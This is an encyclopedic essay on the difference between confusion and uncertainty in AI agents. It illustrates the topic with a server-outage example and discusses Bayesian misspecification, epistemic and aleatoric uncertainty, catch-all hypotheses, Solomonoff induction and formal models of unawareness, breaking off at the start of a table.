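# Confusion as distinct from uncertainty in AI agents

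## What it means to lack the right hypothesis

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An agent is uncertain when it has several hypotheses about the world and does not know which is true. It is confused when it lacks the true hypothesis, or lacks the concepts needed to state it. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about whether confusion is a separate state or just uncertainty that the agent has handled badly.

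Four versions of an invented case show the difference. A company's server has stopped serving its users, and an AI agent with access to the logs must explain why.

- (a) The agent gives 60% probability to a disk fault and 40% to a network fault. One of the two is the cause.
- (b) The agent has the same two hypotheses, and one of them is true, but it has no basis for odds. The system is new and nobody has records of earlier faults.
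- (c) The agent gives 60% and 40% as before, but the cause is a clock change. The server's clock jumped back an hour, and the software then rejected every new login as dated in the future. Clock changes are not a kind of cause on the agent's list.
- (d) "The server" no longer names one machine. Engineers have spread its work over a dozen machines that pass jobs among themselves, and several of them ran normally throughout. "Why did the server fail?" presupposes a single thing that failed, and there is no such thing.

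### Probabilities and choices

An agent's hypothesis space is the set of possibilities to which it gives, or could give, probability. In version (a) the space has two members, and the 60% and 40% that the agent starts with are its prior. When evidence comes in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into new probabilities:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *e* is the evidence, and *P(e | h)* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator, *P(e)*, is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the agent's hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

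Suppose the agent runs a disk check and the disk passes. A faulty disk would pass 20% of the time. If the fault is in the network, the disk is probably fine and would pass 90% of the time. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its pass rate gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the disk and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the network. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives 25% for the disk and 75% for the network.

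On the standard theory of choice, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Here, less downtime is better. Replacing the disk means 2 hours of downtime if the disk is at fault and 6 if the network is. Rerouting the network means 5 hours if the disk is at fault and 1 if the network is. With the original probabilities of 60% for the disk and 40% for the network, replacing the disk averages 3.6 hours of downtime and rerouting averages 3.4, so the agent should reroute even though it thinks the disk is the more likely cause. Machine-learning researchers usually do the same calculation with losses instead of utilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define the risk of a hypothesis as its expected loss.

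In version (b) neither calculation gets started, because both need a prior.

### When the truth is not on the list

Both calculations also assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If one is, the problem is realizable. If the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, the agent's model is misspecified, as in version (c).

Bayes' rule gives no direct warning of this. Say the agent in (c) has run the disk check, which passed, and now runs a network test, which passes too. A faulty network passes that test 5% of the time; a working network passes it 95% of the time. The same arithmetic as before now gives 86% for the disk and 14% for the network. Each test counted against one of the two faults, and a technician who saw both pass might begin to doubt the list. The agent ends up more confident in the disk than it was at the start, because Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses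 it has. The one sign of trouble is in the denominator. Taken together, the agent's hypotheses gave two passes a probability of only 13%, and the rule divides that number out. (Formal tests of surprise work on this discarded number, though 13% is hardly damning by itself.)

Bayesian updating keeps some of its value even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a guarantee that still holds. The surprise of an agent or a hypothesis is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Over any run of evidence, the agent's total surprise exceeds that of a given hypothesis h by at most −log π(h), where π(h) is the hypothesis's prior probability. The network hypothesis has a prior of 40%, so the agent's total surprise can exceed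 that hypothesis's by at most about 1.3 bits, however long the logs are.

So the agent predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis. In (c), that hypothesis is the less bad of two wrong ones, and the agent's job is not prediction. *Embedded Agency* also lists what can fail without realizability. The agent's probabilities may oscillate forever, and they may not match real frequencies. Its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misjudge hidden variables and get the causal structure wrong. An agent that has to explain an outage must find a hidden cause, which the guarantee does not cover.

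A longer list of hypotheses helps only up to a point. AIXI, a theoretical agent that researchers use as an ideal of general intelligence, spreads its prior over a vast class of computable environments. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside this class, so any analysis that assumes the class includes the true environment no longer applies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem for a version of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions along with everything else, because AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. Ordinary agents are in a worse position because they are smaller than the world they live in and cannot hold an exact model of it.

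Much of the working literature assumes that the right hypothesis is among those being considered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines misspecification, then assumes in all its remaining chapters that the model class includes the truth. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that there had been little theoretical study of reinforcement learning (learning by reward) when the environment is outside the hypothesis class.

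Version (d) goes wrong earlier, in the agent's ontology, which is the kinds of things and states it uses to model the world. This agent's ontology contains an object, the server, that doesn't exist. Adding "clock change" to the list repairs (c), but adding another fault of "the server" can't repair (d), because there is no single machine to have the fault. The agent has to replace "the server" with something else, perhaps the whole pool or the router in front of it, and then ask its question again. If its standing goal was to keep "the server" running, it also has to work out what that goal now means, which is a small example of what the literature calls an ontological crisis.

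### Chance and ignorance

Machine-learning researchers have a standard way of dividing uncertainty in two, and one might expect confusion to fit somewhere in it. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world; epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The words come, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes, from the Latin *alea*, for rolling dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a dictionary. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land. Somebody who is asked whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but can look it up. (It means "head".)

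The uncertainty in version (a) is epistemic, because an engineer who opens the machine will resolve it. A worn disk that returns an error on one read in a thousand, at unpredictable moments, would be a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers commonly measure aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains under each hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses, and epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among the hypotheses.

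Version (c) also looks epistemic, since the agent lacks a piece of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman class it that way, as "model uncertainty", their term for doubt about whether the hypothesis space is the right one. They concede that the usual analysis of learning from data leaves model uncertainty out, because the learner would need to spread its belief over rival hypothesis spaces, which they think infeasible in practice. They defend the omission on the grounds that very flexible learners, such as deep neural networks, can come close to any function, so model uncertainty all but disappears. But they acknowledge that this defence takes other assumptions for granted, and one of their examples is close to the clock change. A learner can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses. If a new rule then allows a toss to count as "invalid", an outcome the learner never considered, the estimate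 doesn't help it predict that outcome.

Measured epistemic uncertainty reflects disagreement only among the hypotheses the agent has. If another log entry raised the disk fault from 86% to 99%, that measure would be close to zero, and the agent would still be wrong about the cause. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show a related effect in neural networks. They generated data from a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, with a lot of noise. They then trained a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the epistemic estimate. On the left, the networks systematically missed the curve. The ensemble counted this error as noise in the data, and its epistemic estimate there stayed low. This is not strictly version (c), because a neural network can represent such a curve and only the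 training method kept these networks from learning it. However, Jiménez and colleagues point out that the estimators also leave out error that arises when the truth is outside the hypothesis space.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies in part that users can still trust such estimates locally if the model is what the paper calls epistemically calibrated. It gets that result by averaging around the model's own fixed predictions, whereas Jiménez and colleagues measure distance from the true probability. When all of an agent's hypotheses are false, the distance from the true probability is what matters.

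Researchers also disagree about whether model error counts as epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found at least two schools. When a straight-line model is fitted to curved data, one school calls the leftover error aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it while the model stays a straight line. The other says the error cannot be aleatoric, because a better class of models would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty also has conflicting definitions. Suppose a learner has narrowed its options to two hypotheses that make opposite predictions with full confidence. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. Kato and colleagues (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, identify three possible ways to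 relate misspecification to epistemic uncertainty.

A learner can remain uncertain after unlimited data of one kind without being confused. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example. All the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip. The learner must predict a label in a second region, where a hidden bit determines the label. It lacks exactly one bit of information, all of which the disagreement measure counts as epistemic. Data from the first region never reduce this uncertainty, while a single observation in the second removes it. Young uses this to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the disagreement term and the part that more training data will remove, though both views are common. Similarly, if the server's logs cover only months without a clock change, they never show how the software behaves on the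 night of one. Young's learner is not confused, because its hypothesis space includes both values of the hidden bit and it is uncertain only about which one is correct.

Version (d) fits the split even less well. Kirchhof and colleagues consider an AI agent whose user has not made the task clear, and call the resulting uncertainty "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic". They represent it by averaging over the tasks the user might have in mind, weighted by probability. This works for a milder case than (d), in which "the server" might mean the router or the database machine and the agent could find out by asking the user. It helps less with (d) itself, because if the user also believes that there is one machine, there is no intended meaning to recover.

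Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, proposes a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, for doubt about whether an analysis uses the right variables, categories and models. (The essay is a review, and Fauriat discloses that Anthropic's Claude generated its prose.) It mainly claims that whatever an analysis leaves out "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". The clock change fits this description, since the agent grew more confident in its presence. But Fauriat's category also includes the unmeasurable uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, and therefore version (b), where the true cause is on the list and only the odds are missing. A table of fault rates could help the agent in (b) but not the agent in (c).

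### Noticing confusion

The everyday idea of "noticing confusion" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), part of *Noticing Confusion*, a series on Read the Sequences about why rational expectations are useful. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning, has since presented the idea as a skill in *elementary skills my dear rationalist*.

Yudkowsky describes a chatroom where someone asked for advice on behalf of a friend. The friend said he had sudden chest pains, and that an ambulance crew had come, told him it was nothing, and left. Yudkowsky found the story odd because he believed that ambulance crews have to take such patients to hospital. But he explained the oddity away by reasoning that doctors had often been calm about symptoms that alarmed him, so this must be nothing too. The friend turned out to have invented the whole thing.

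The essay argues that a reasoner should treat the feeling that an explanation is forced as evidence that either their model or the report they are trying to explain is false, and should stop to find out which. This advice rests on the idea that a model that could explain any outcome equally well contains no knowledge. In terms of Bayes' rule, such a model gives every outcome the same probability, so it has not predicted any of them.

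The essay's only evidence that the feeling is reliable is one anecdote, which Yudkowsky says he may not remember exactly. A commenter objected that people remember the hunches that came true and forget the others. The anecdote also differs from version (c). Yudkowsky could easily have considered the hypothesis "Strangers on the internet make things up", and he says he had all the information he needed. The agent in (c) has no such hypothesis available, so to notice its confusion it would have to doubt the list without knowing what is missing from it. In version (d), there may be no strain to notice as long as the agent can interpret each new observation as information about "the server".

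### Four views

There are four main views of what is going on in (c) and (d).

- Confusion is ordinary uncertainty: a careful agent reserves some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis "none of the possibilities I have thought of", and (c) is then just (a) with a third entry.
- Confusion is unawareness: the agent does not think a clock change improbable but has no thought of it at all, and a theory of belief has to represent that state separately.
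- Confusion is uncertainty without exact probabilities: (c) is a relative of (b), and the agent should reason with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one.
- Confusion is a fault in the concepts: (d) is the central case, and no way of assigning probabilities will mend a question that is badly posed.

Ways of lacking the right hypothesis differ partly in whether the agent can detect its own confusion. If the agent assigns a probability to a catch-all hypothesis, that none of its specific hypotheses is true, evidence can in principle raise that probability like any other. An agent that is simply unaware of the true cause can at most notice that its predictions keep failing, and an agent with the wrong concepts may not notice even that.

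The views also differ on whether confusion should change what the agent does. An agent with a catch-all hypothesis can keep maximizing expected utility, but only if it can assign a value to outcomes it has not imagined, which is a demanding condition. The other views leave more room for a different decision rule, or for steps such as delaying an irreversible repair.

Experiments still need to establish whether present AI systems notice this state and report it. A language model that declines to answer or says that it does not know might be in the position of the agent in (a) or the agent in (c). The user needs to know which, because another test of the disk would help the agent in (a) but only mislead the agent in (c).

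## The view that confusion is ordinary uncertainty

On this view, the agent in version (c) made the ordinary mistake of assigning no probability to causes missing from its list. An engineer who had dealt with a few outages would have reserved some probability for such causes, and could then have applied Bayes' rule and expected utility as usual. Defenders of the view hold that a single probability function is enough, provided it covers everything that could be true. An agent can try to meet that condition by adding a catch-all hypothesis to a short list, or by starting with a list long enough to omit almost nothing.

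### Adding a catch-all

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed the catch-all in a 1970 essay on scientific inference, as a way for a reasoner to keep an open mind. The essay's main principle was the tempering condition. As Shimony restated it in *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a prior high enough that it could be accepted by the end of the investigation. A catch-all gives the same chance to hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give a medical example, where the discovery of a new disease turns part of the old catch-all into an explicit hypothesis about what causes patients' symptoms.

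Suppose the server agent gives 50% to a disk fault, 30% to a network fault and 20% to a catch-all. The logs then show that the outage began within seconds of 2 a.m. Say that 1% of disk faults and 2% of network faults begin that close to the hour. To update, the agent also needs a likelihood for the catch-all, which is the probability that an outage with some other cause would begin that close to the hour. If the other causes occur at random times, 1% is about right. If many of them are scheduled events, such as backups or expiring certificates, the likelihood could be 50%.

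| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of an on-the-hour start | Result if the catch-all's likelihood is 1% | Result if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk fault | 50% | 1% | 38.5% | 4.5% |
| Network fault | 30% | 2% | 46.2% | 5.4% |
| Catch-all | 20% | 1% or 50% | 15.4% | 90.1% |

Defenders of a single probability function can point to the last column, where the agent used only Bayes' rule and came to suspect, correctly, that its list is missing something. Critics can point out that the agent has the same evidence in the last two columns, yet ends up fairly sure that the cause is on its list in one and fairly sure that it isn't in the other. The difference comes from the catch-all's likelihood, a number the agent may have had no good reason to choose. A likelihood of 5.5% would bring the catch-all to even odds. The odds of disk to network are 5 to 6 in both columns, because the catch-all's numbers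 cancel out of that comparison.

The agent can't avoid the difficulty by making the catch-all's prior tiny. With a prior of 2% and a likelihood of 50%, the catch-all's probability still rises to about 43%. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) gives an extreme case. An urn holds 10<sup>15</sup> balls, and repeated coin flips decided how it was filled. With probability about one half, all the balls but one carry the letter A and the remaining ball carries a Z. With probability about a quarter, all but one carry a B and the remaining ball again carries a Z, and so on through the alphabet. The last possibility, that every ball carries a Z, has a prior of about 1.5 in a hundred million.

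Someone draws a ball, and it is a Z. A reasoner who had left out the all-Z urn as too unlikely to matter would still give the A urn about 50%, since all the remaining theories made a Z equally improbable. A reasoner who had kept it would give the A urn about three chances in a hundred million. (The paper prints a figure ten times larger, which doesn't match its inputs.) Fitelson and Thomason conclude that a reasoner may ignore improbable or unknown theories only if it is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if some known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely. No known theory makes an outage that starts exactly on the hour reasonably likely, so an agent without a catch-all is taking a real risk.

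### Whether the catch-all's numbers can be principled

According to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Shimony did not give the catch-all a number, and most philosophers who have since written about it agree with him. Wesley Salmon thought estimating its likelihood in particular was hopeless, because it would mean guessing the future history of science. Richard Bradley asked what basis anyone could have for assigning probabilities to possibilities they know nothing about. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that scientists usually settle a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, but there is no theory behind the catch-all to compare.

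Wenmackers and Romeijn also report John Earman's worry that later theories will start with smaller and smaller priors, because each new theory takes its prior out of the catch-all. If the catch-all begins at 20% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 0.02%. This seems to breach the tempering condition, but strong evidence can make up for a low prior, so a low prior is a less serious problem than having no likelihood at all. Suppose each of several independent observations is 25 times more likely under the tenth theory than under a rival that starts at 30%. After two such observations the tenth theory is still less probable than the rival, but after three it is about ten times more probable.

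The fullest answer to the charge comes from de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Awareness growth is coming to entertain a possibility that one did not have in mind before. Many philosophers think that it forces a change in standard Bayesian theory, because the standard theory can represent it only with a catch-all. De Canson reconstructs their case against the catch-all as an argument with three premises:

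1. The agent does not know what the catch-all says.
2. If an agent does not know what a hypothesis says, it cannot work out how the evidence bears on it, and so has no way to give it a probability.
3. A theory of belief should not use hypotheses whose probability nobody can work out.

De Canson attacks the second premise first. In her first example, someone has been given a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories, but they know that the friend who gave it to them loves experimental literature, so they have good reason to think it is probably neither. They can be confident in the catch-all without being able to say what else a book might be. Her second example is a physicist who has read Henri Poincaré on abandoned theories. This physicist expects today's theories to be abandoned too, and so has good grounds for giving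 most of their belief to theories that nobody has formulated. In both cases the agent knows something about the catch-all, which is enough to connect it to the evidence.

The first premise is hard to state precisely. Understanding a hypothesis can't require listing every instance, since nobody can list every novel. Recognising an instance when shown one is too weak a test, because the recipient can recognise a book that is neither a novel nor poems. Giving an example is also too weak, since the recipient could point to the nearest such book on the shelf. Even a good definition of understanding might not separate catch-alls from other hypotheses. A layperson who hears that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else understands the first two no better than the third.

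The third premise would rule out far too much. The recipient may know exactly what novels and poems are and still have no idea which the friend would choose. Scientists often can't tell which of two fully stated theories their data support. De Canson argues that if Bayesians had to give up every hypothesis that is hard to weigh, they would have to give up much of what they use Bayesian theory for. And with the experimental friend, "neither" is easier to weigh than "novel".

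De Canson also asks how critics of the catch-all would model people who plainly have one in mind, such as a physicist who thinks the true theory is still unwritten. To describe that physicist accurately, the critics would have to include the thing they object to. Two of them, Steele and Stefánsson, concede part of this in *Beyond Uncertainty*, where they accept that people seem to learn when they are likely to have missed something. In one of their cases, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus and doesn't think of the possibility that the moth will itself become a pest. The moth controlled the cactus in Australia in the 1920s, but other species introduced there did harm. A conservationist who knew that record could have expected some unforeseen harm without being able to say what it would be.

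Records of this kind are probably the best hope for a principled catch-all, and they can supply a likelihood as well as a prior. For example, the company might have notes on 200 past outages. In 40 of them, the cause was not on the engineers' first list, and 20 of those 40 began on the hour. Without knowing what the missing cause is, the agent can then give its catch-all a prior of 20% and a likelihood of 50%, which leads to a posterior of 90%, as in the table.

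The argument has two weak points. First, de Canson's examples explain why someone might find the catch-all probable, but they help less with interpreting new evidence. The recipient can't infer from the friend's taste in literature how heavy an experimental book is likely to be, so weighing the parcel would raise Salmon's difficulty again. The company's notes avoid this only because someone recorded starting times. Second, engineers have presumably added the 40 surprising causes to the list, and the causes that remain in the catch-all may behave quite differently. Still, the agent's estimate is no worse than many that people make about explicit hypotheses from old data, which is de Canson's point. The critics have shown that estimates for the catch-all are often poor, but not that they go wrong differently from other poor estimates.

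### Finer distinctions within a fixed space

De Canson then argues that standard Bayesian theory accounts well for what happens when the recipient learns of new possibilities. This seems to happen in three ways. The recipient might realise that the book could be a hardback or a paperback, which cuts across the genres they already had. They might learn that poems can be in prose or in verse, which divides one of those genres. Or they might hear of short stories, which are neither novels nor poems.

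Philosophers agree that in the first two cases the agent's old possibilities split into finer ones. Many treat short stories differently, as an addition from outside that makes the whole space of possibilities bigger. On de Canson's refinement view, all three are splits. The recipient's original space already contained "novel", "poems" and "other". On hearing of short stories, they divide "other" into "stories" and a smaller "other". If they had given 50% to novels, 30% to poems and 20% to the rest, they might now give 15% to stories and 5% to what remains. The space has stayed the same size, and the recipient has become more discerning about one region of it. (Whether the odds between novels and poems should always survive such a change is a separate dispute, about a rule called reverse Bayesianism.)

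De Canson argues that the model has to include "other" whether or not it is needed to make room for later discoveries. A probability function that covers a proposition also covers its negation, so an agent with a degree of belief in "novel or poems" also has one in "neither". Likewise, anyone with a degree of belief that it will rain also has one that it will stay dry, and nobody calls the second proposition a catch-all. The theory represents only a proposition's probability and its logical relations to other propositions, so it cannot mark some propositions as properly thought of and others as mere remainders.

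For version (c), this means that learning about clock changes is the same kind of event as learning that there are two kinds of disk fault. This makes the account simpler, and Steele and Stefánsson call it more elegant even though they prefer a different model. However, it works only if the agent already had an "other" to split. De Canson considers a recipient who is convinced that every book *must* be a novel or a collection of poems. This person fails to see that "neither" is possible, rather than merely thinking it improbable, and so breaks the standard theory's requirement that an agent recognise what is and isn't necessary. De Canson classes this under logical omniscience, the old complaint that Bayesian theory requires agents to know all of logic, and says that awareness growth adds nothing new to it.

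That reply protects the theory, since every theory of ideal belief has trouble with agents who fall short of the ideal. It does much less for the agent in (c), whose 60% and 40% already add up to one. In practice, this differs little from giving the catch-all a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of zero and one for matters of logic, a principle he called Cromwell's rule. Following it would keep an agent out of (c), but an agent already there needs some other way out, which the refinement view does not supply.

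### A space with almost nothing outside it

The other approach is to write down so many hypotheses that a catch-all has little left to catch. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious version in 1964. The agent considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, where each program assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. It then predicts with a weighted average of them all:

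$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the sequence of observations so far, ν<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the *i*-th hypothesis gives to that sequence, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that hypothesis's prior weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of about 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler hypotheses get more weight, but every hypothesis gets a weight above zero.

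The guarantee on surprise that held for the server agent's two hypotheses holds here too, because the average can't fall below any one of its terms. The server agent's best hypothesis was wrong, but this list includes every computable hypothesis, so if the world is computable, the best one is true. If the shortest program for the true process is 1,000 bits long, the agent's total surprise exceeds that of someone who already knew the truth by at most about 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million observations.

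So an agent of this kind would need no warning about clock changes. The sum would include programs in which clocks jump back from the start, with small weights that would grow to dominate once the logs supported those programs. Even version (d) looks less troubling, since a program that reproduces the logs of a dozen machines does not need an object called "the server". (Whether the agent's goals would still mean anything inside such a program is a problem for the view that confusion lies in the concepts.) But the limit applies only to the total, and a large part of that total might come from the one night when the clock changes. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes each program's length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which matters little in the long run but can matter a lot when data are scarce.

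The bigger problem is that no computer can calculate *M*. If one could, someone could write a program that calculates which of 0 and 1 the agent considers more likely to come next, and outputs the other. The agent would incur at least one bit of surprise at every step, so its total surprise would grow without limit. But the program is finite and deterministic, so it is one of the hypotheses in the sum, and the guarantee puts a fixed limit on the agent's total surprise. Both can't be true, so *M* is not computable. For any predictor that a real machine could run, the same method produces a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

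A program can approximate *M* from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can never determine how close it has come. A practical agent has to shorten the list of programs, perhaps to those that are short and run quickly, and it then lacks any possibility left off the list. An agent inside the world it models has a further problem. If it tests every hypothesis that takes up to an hour to run, then its own work takes more than an hour, and so does any exact simulation of a world that contains it. That world is therefore not on its list. A faster computer doesn't solve this, because the world containing it also takes more computation to simulate. Infra-Bayesianism responds by giving up exact probabilities, so it belongs with the view that confusion is uncertainty without them.

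Statisticians have a more modest tool that does run on real machines, the nonparametric prior. It does not fix the number of categories in advance, and it always leaves some probability for a new one. In the best-known example, the Dirichlet process, the probability that the next case belongs to a new category is α/(*n* + α), where *n* is the number of cases so far and α is a number the modeller chooses. A category that has appeared *m* times has probability *m*/(*n* + α). If the company has had 24 disk faults and 14 network faults, and α is 2, the next outage has a 60% chance of being a disk fault, a 35% chance of being a network fault and a 5% chance of being something new.

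This catch-all has a definite prior. The model also gives it a likelihood, using a distribution over what a new category might look like, called the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution treats every rate of on-the-hour starts, from 0% to 100%, as equally probable. A new kind of outage then has a 50% chance of beginning on the hour, because 50% is the average of those rates. With the same likelihoods as before for the disk and the network, an outage at exactly 2 a.m. raises the probability of a new kind from 5% to about 66%. The chance of a new kind also falls as cases accumulate, which fits the fact that causes leave the catch-all once they are discovered.

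The formula avoids guessing the future history of science, but it requires someone to choose α and the base distribution, and these choices may be no easier to justify than Salmon's missing likelihood. It also assumes that past outages are a fair guide to how likely a new kind is. After 998 outages, an agent with α = 2 gives a new kind a probability of 0.2%, even if engineers replaced all the software the night before. And a new category can differ from the old ones only in features that the model already describes. If the logs record only starting times and error counts, the agent can conclude that this outage is unlike the others, but not that somebody changed the clock.

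### Adding hypotheses along the way

If no usable list is complete, an agent will sometimes have to add a hypothesis partway through an inquiry. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" gives rules for doing so that keep the catch-all without assigning it a probability. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes test positive. A clean kitchen would produce that result once in ten billion times and a careless one about three times in ten thousand, so if the inspector began with even odds, "careless" is now more than three million times as probable as "clean". But the result is so improbable under either hypothesis that she starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test come out positive.

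Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to handle this. In the "vocal" form, the inspector gives the catch-all a prior and a likelihood but leaves both as unknown symbols. The probability of every other hypothesis then depends on these symbols, so she can't calculate it as a number, but she can calculate the ratio between any two because the symbols cancel. In the "silent" form, she leaves the catch-all out and treats all her probabilities as conditional on the truth being on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent form most of the time and switching to the vocal form when adding a new hypothesis. The inspector then takes "contaminated strips" out of the catch-all, gives it the prior it would have had if she had thought of it at the start, and updates on the old evidence again. With equal priors, contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

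The rules also deal with Earman's problem of shrinking priors. Because the catch-all has no definite probability, new hypotheses don't draw on a fixed amount that could run out, so the tenth need not start with a lower prior than the first.

The drawback, which Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept, is that the agent has only conditional beliefs. The inspector can say that if one of her three hypotheses is true, it is almost certainly the strips, but not how likely it is that one of them is true. In the server example, the agent would know that the odds of disk to network are 5 to 6, but not whether the catch-all stands at 15% or 90%, which an engineer would want to know before ordering a new disk. Strictly speaking, the compromise also means giving up the claim that one probability function is enough, since leaving the catch-all's numbers open amounts to using a set of functions.

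It also has a technical drawback. If a standard Bayesian's initial hypotheses include the true one, their predictions eventually converge with those of the truth. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules lose this guarantee. New hypotheses may keep arriving that fit the data so far but are wrong about what comes next. If old evidence counts fully in favour of each one, the agent may keep switching to the latest and never settle on the truth, even after somebody has proposed it. Sterkenburg and De Heide's "forward-looking" version restores a form of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for existing data. Under that rule, the five positive tests no longer favour the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, and the inspector would need new evidence, for example from trying a strip on something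 she knows to be clean.

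## The view that unawareness is a state of its own

Giving the catch-all a probability of zero reproduces the arithmetic of version (c), but economists and logicians who study unawareness think it misdescribes the agent. Suppose an engineer asks, "Could the clock have changed?" An agent that had already ruled out clock changes would learn nothing from the question, but the agent in (c) would gain a new possibility. It might check the clock at once, even though the question contains no evidence about the outage. A low probability would also misdescribe the agent. An agent that gives clock changes 1% can report that number and use it to decide whether a test is worth running. The agent in (c) has no such number while it is unaware, and asking for one would make it aware of the possibility.

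Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argue that the difference is whether an agent knows that it is ignorant. In their example, someone signs a contract to build a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. He does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he *knows* that he does not know about them. The agent in version (a), by contrast, knows that it does not know whether the disk is at fault.

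Writers on the subject use "awareness" in several senses. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, lists four: being able to entertain a possibility, paying attention to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it in a given time. Elliott uses the first. For example, a man from an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo can't hold beliefs or doubts about how far north kangaroos live, or even suspend judgement on the question. Steele and Stefánsson count many more cases as unawareness, because for them an agent is aware of a possibility only if the agent could take it into account in the present decision without more evidence or reflection.

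The choice matters for an AI agent built on a language model. Such an agent was almost certainly trained on text about clock changes and could discuss them if someone mentioned them. It is therefore aware of them in Elliott's sense, but may still be unaware of them in Steele and Stefánsson's. Elliott points out that many of the usual formal conditions on awareness fit the first sense best.

### States, events and knowledge

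The standard model in economics starts with a set of states, Ω, where each state is a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. "The disk has failed", for example, is the set of all states in which it has. At each state ω, the agent considers some set of states possible, written *P*(ω). It knows an event if the event holds in every state it considers possible:

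$$K(E) = \{\omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

*K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows *E*, so it is also an event that the agent can know or not know. *K*¬*K*(*E*), where ¬ means "not", is the event that the agent knows that it does not know *E*.

In the textbook version, *P* divides the states into separate groups, and the agent can tell the groups apart but not the states within a group. Such an agent always knows when it does not know something, which rules out unawareness. Some economists therefore tried a looser *P*. Dekel and colleagues explain the idea with a Sherlock Holmes story adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos. If a human intruder had come in the night (state *a*), the dog would have barked. If a strange dog had come (state *b*), the cat would have howled. Neither animal made a sound, so nobody came (state *c*). Holmes sees this, but Watson misses the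 significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible.

In state *c*, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He doesn't know that he doesn't know it either, because he still considers *a* possible, and in *a* he would know. This looks like unawareness of the intruder, but the model also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware. He is in this condition only in state *c*, so "Watson is unaware of the intruder" is the same event as *c*. Watson never knows that *c* is the true state, and he always knows that he doesn't know it, which makes him aware of that event. He could hardly be aware of it without having an intruder in mind.

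### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that no choice of *P* avoids this kind of problem. They added an operator *U*, where *U*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of *E*. They required only that *U* meet three conditions, without defining it in terms of knowledge, and combined these conditions with necessitation, a standard assumption about knowledge.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
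|---|---|---|
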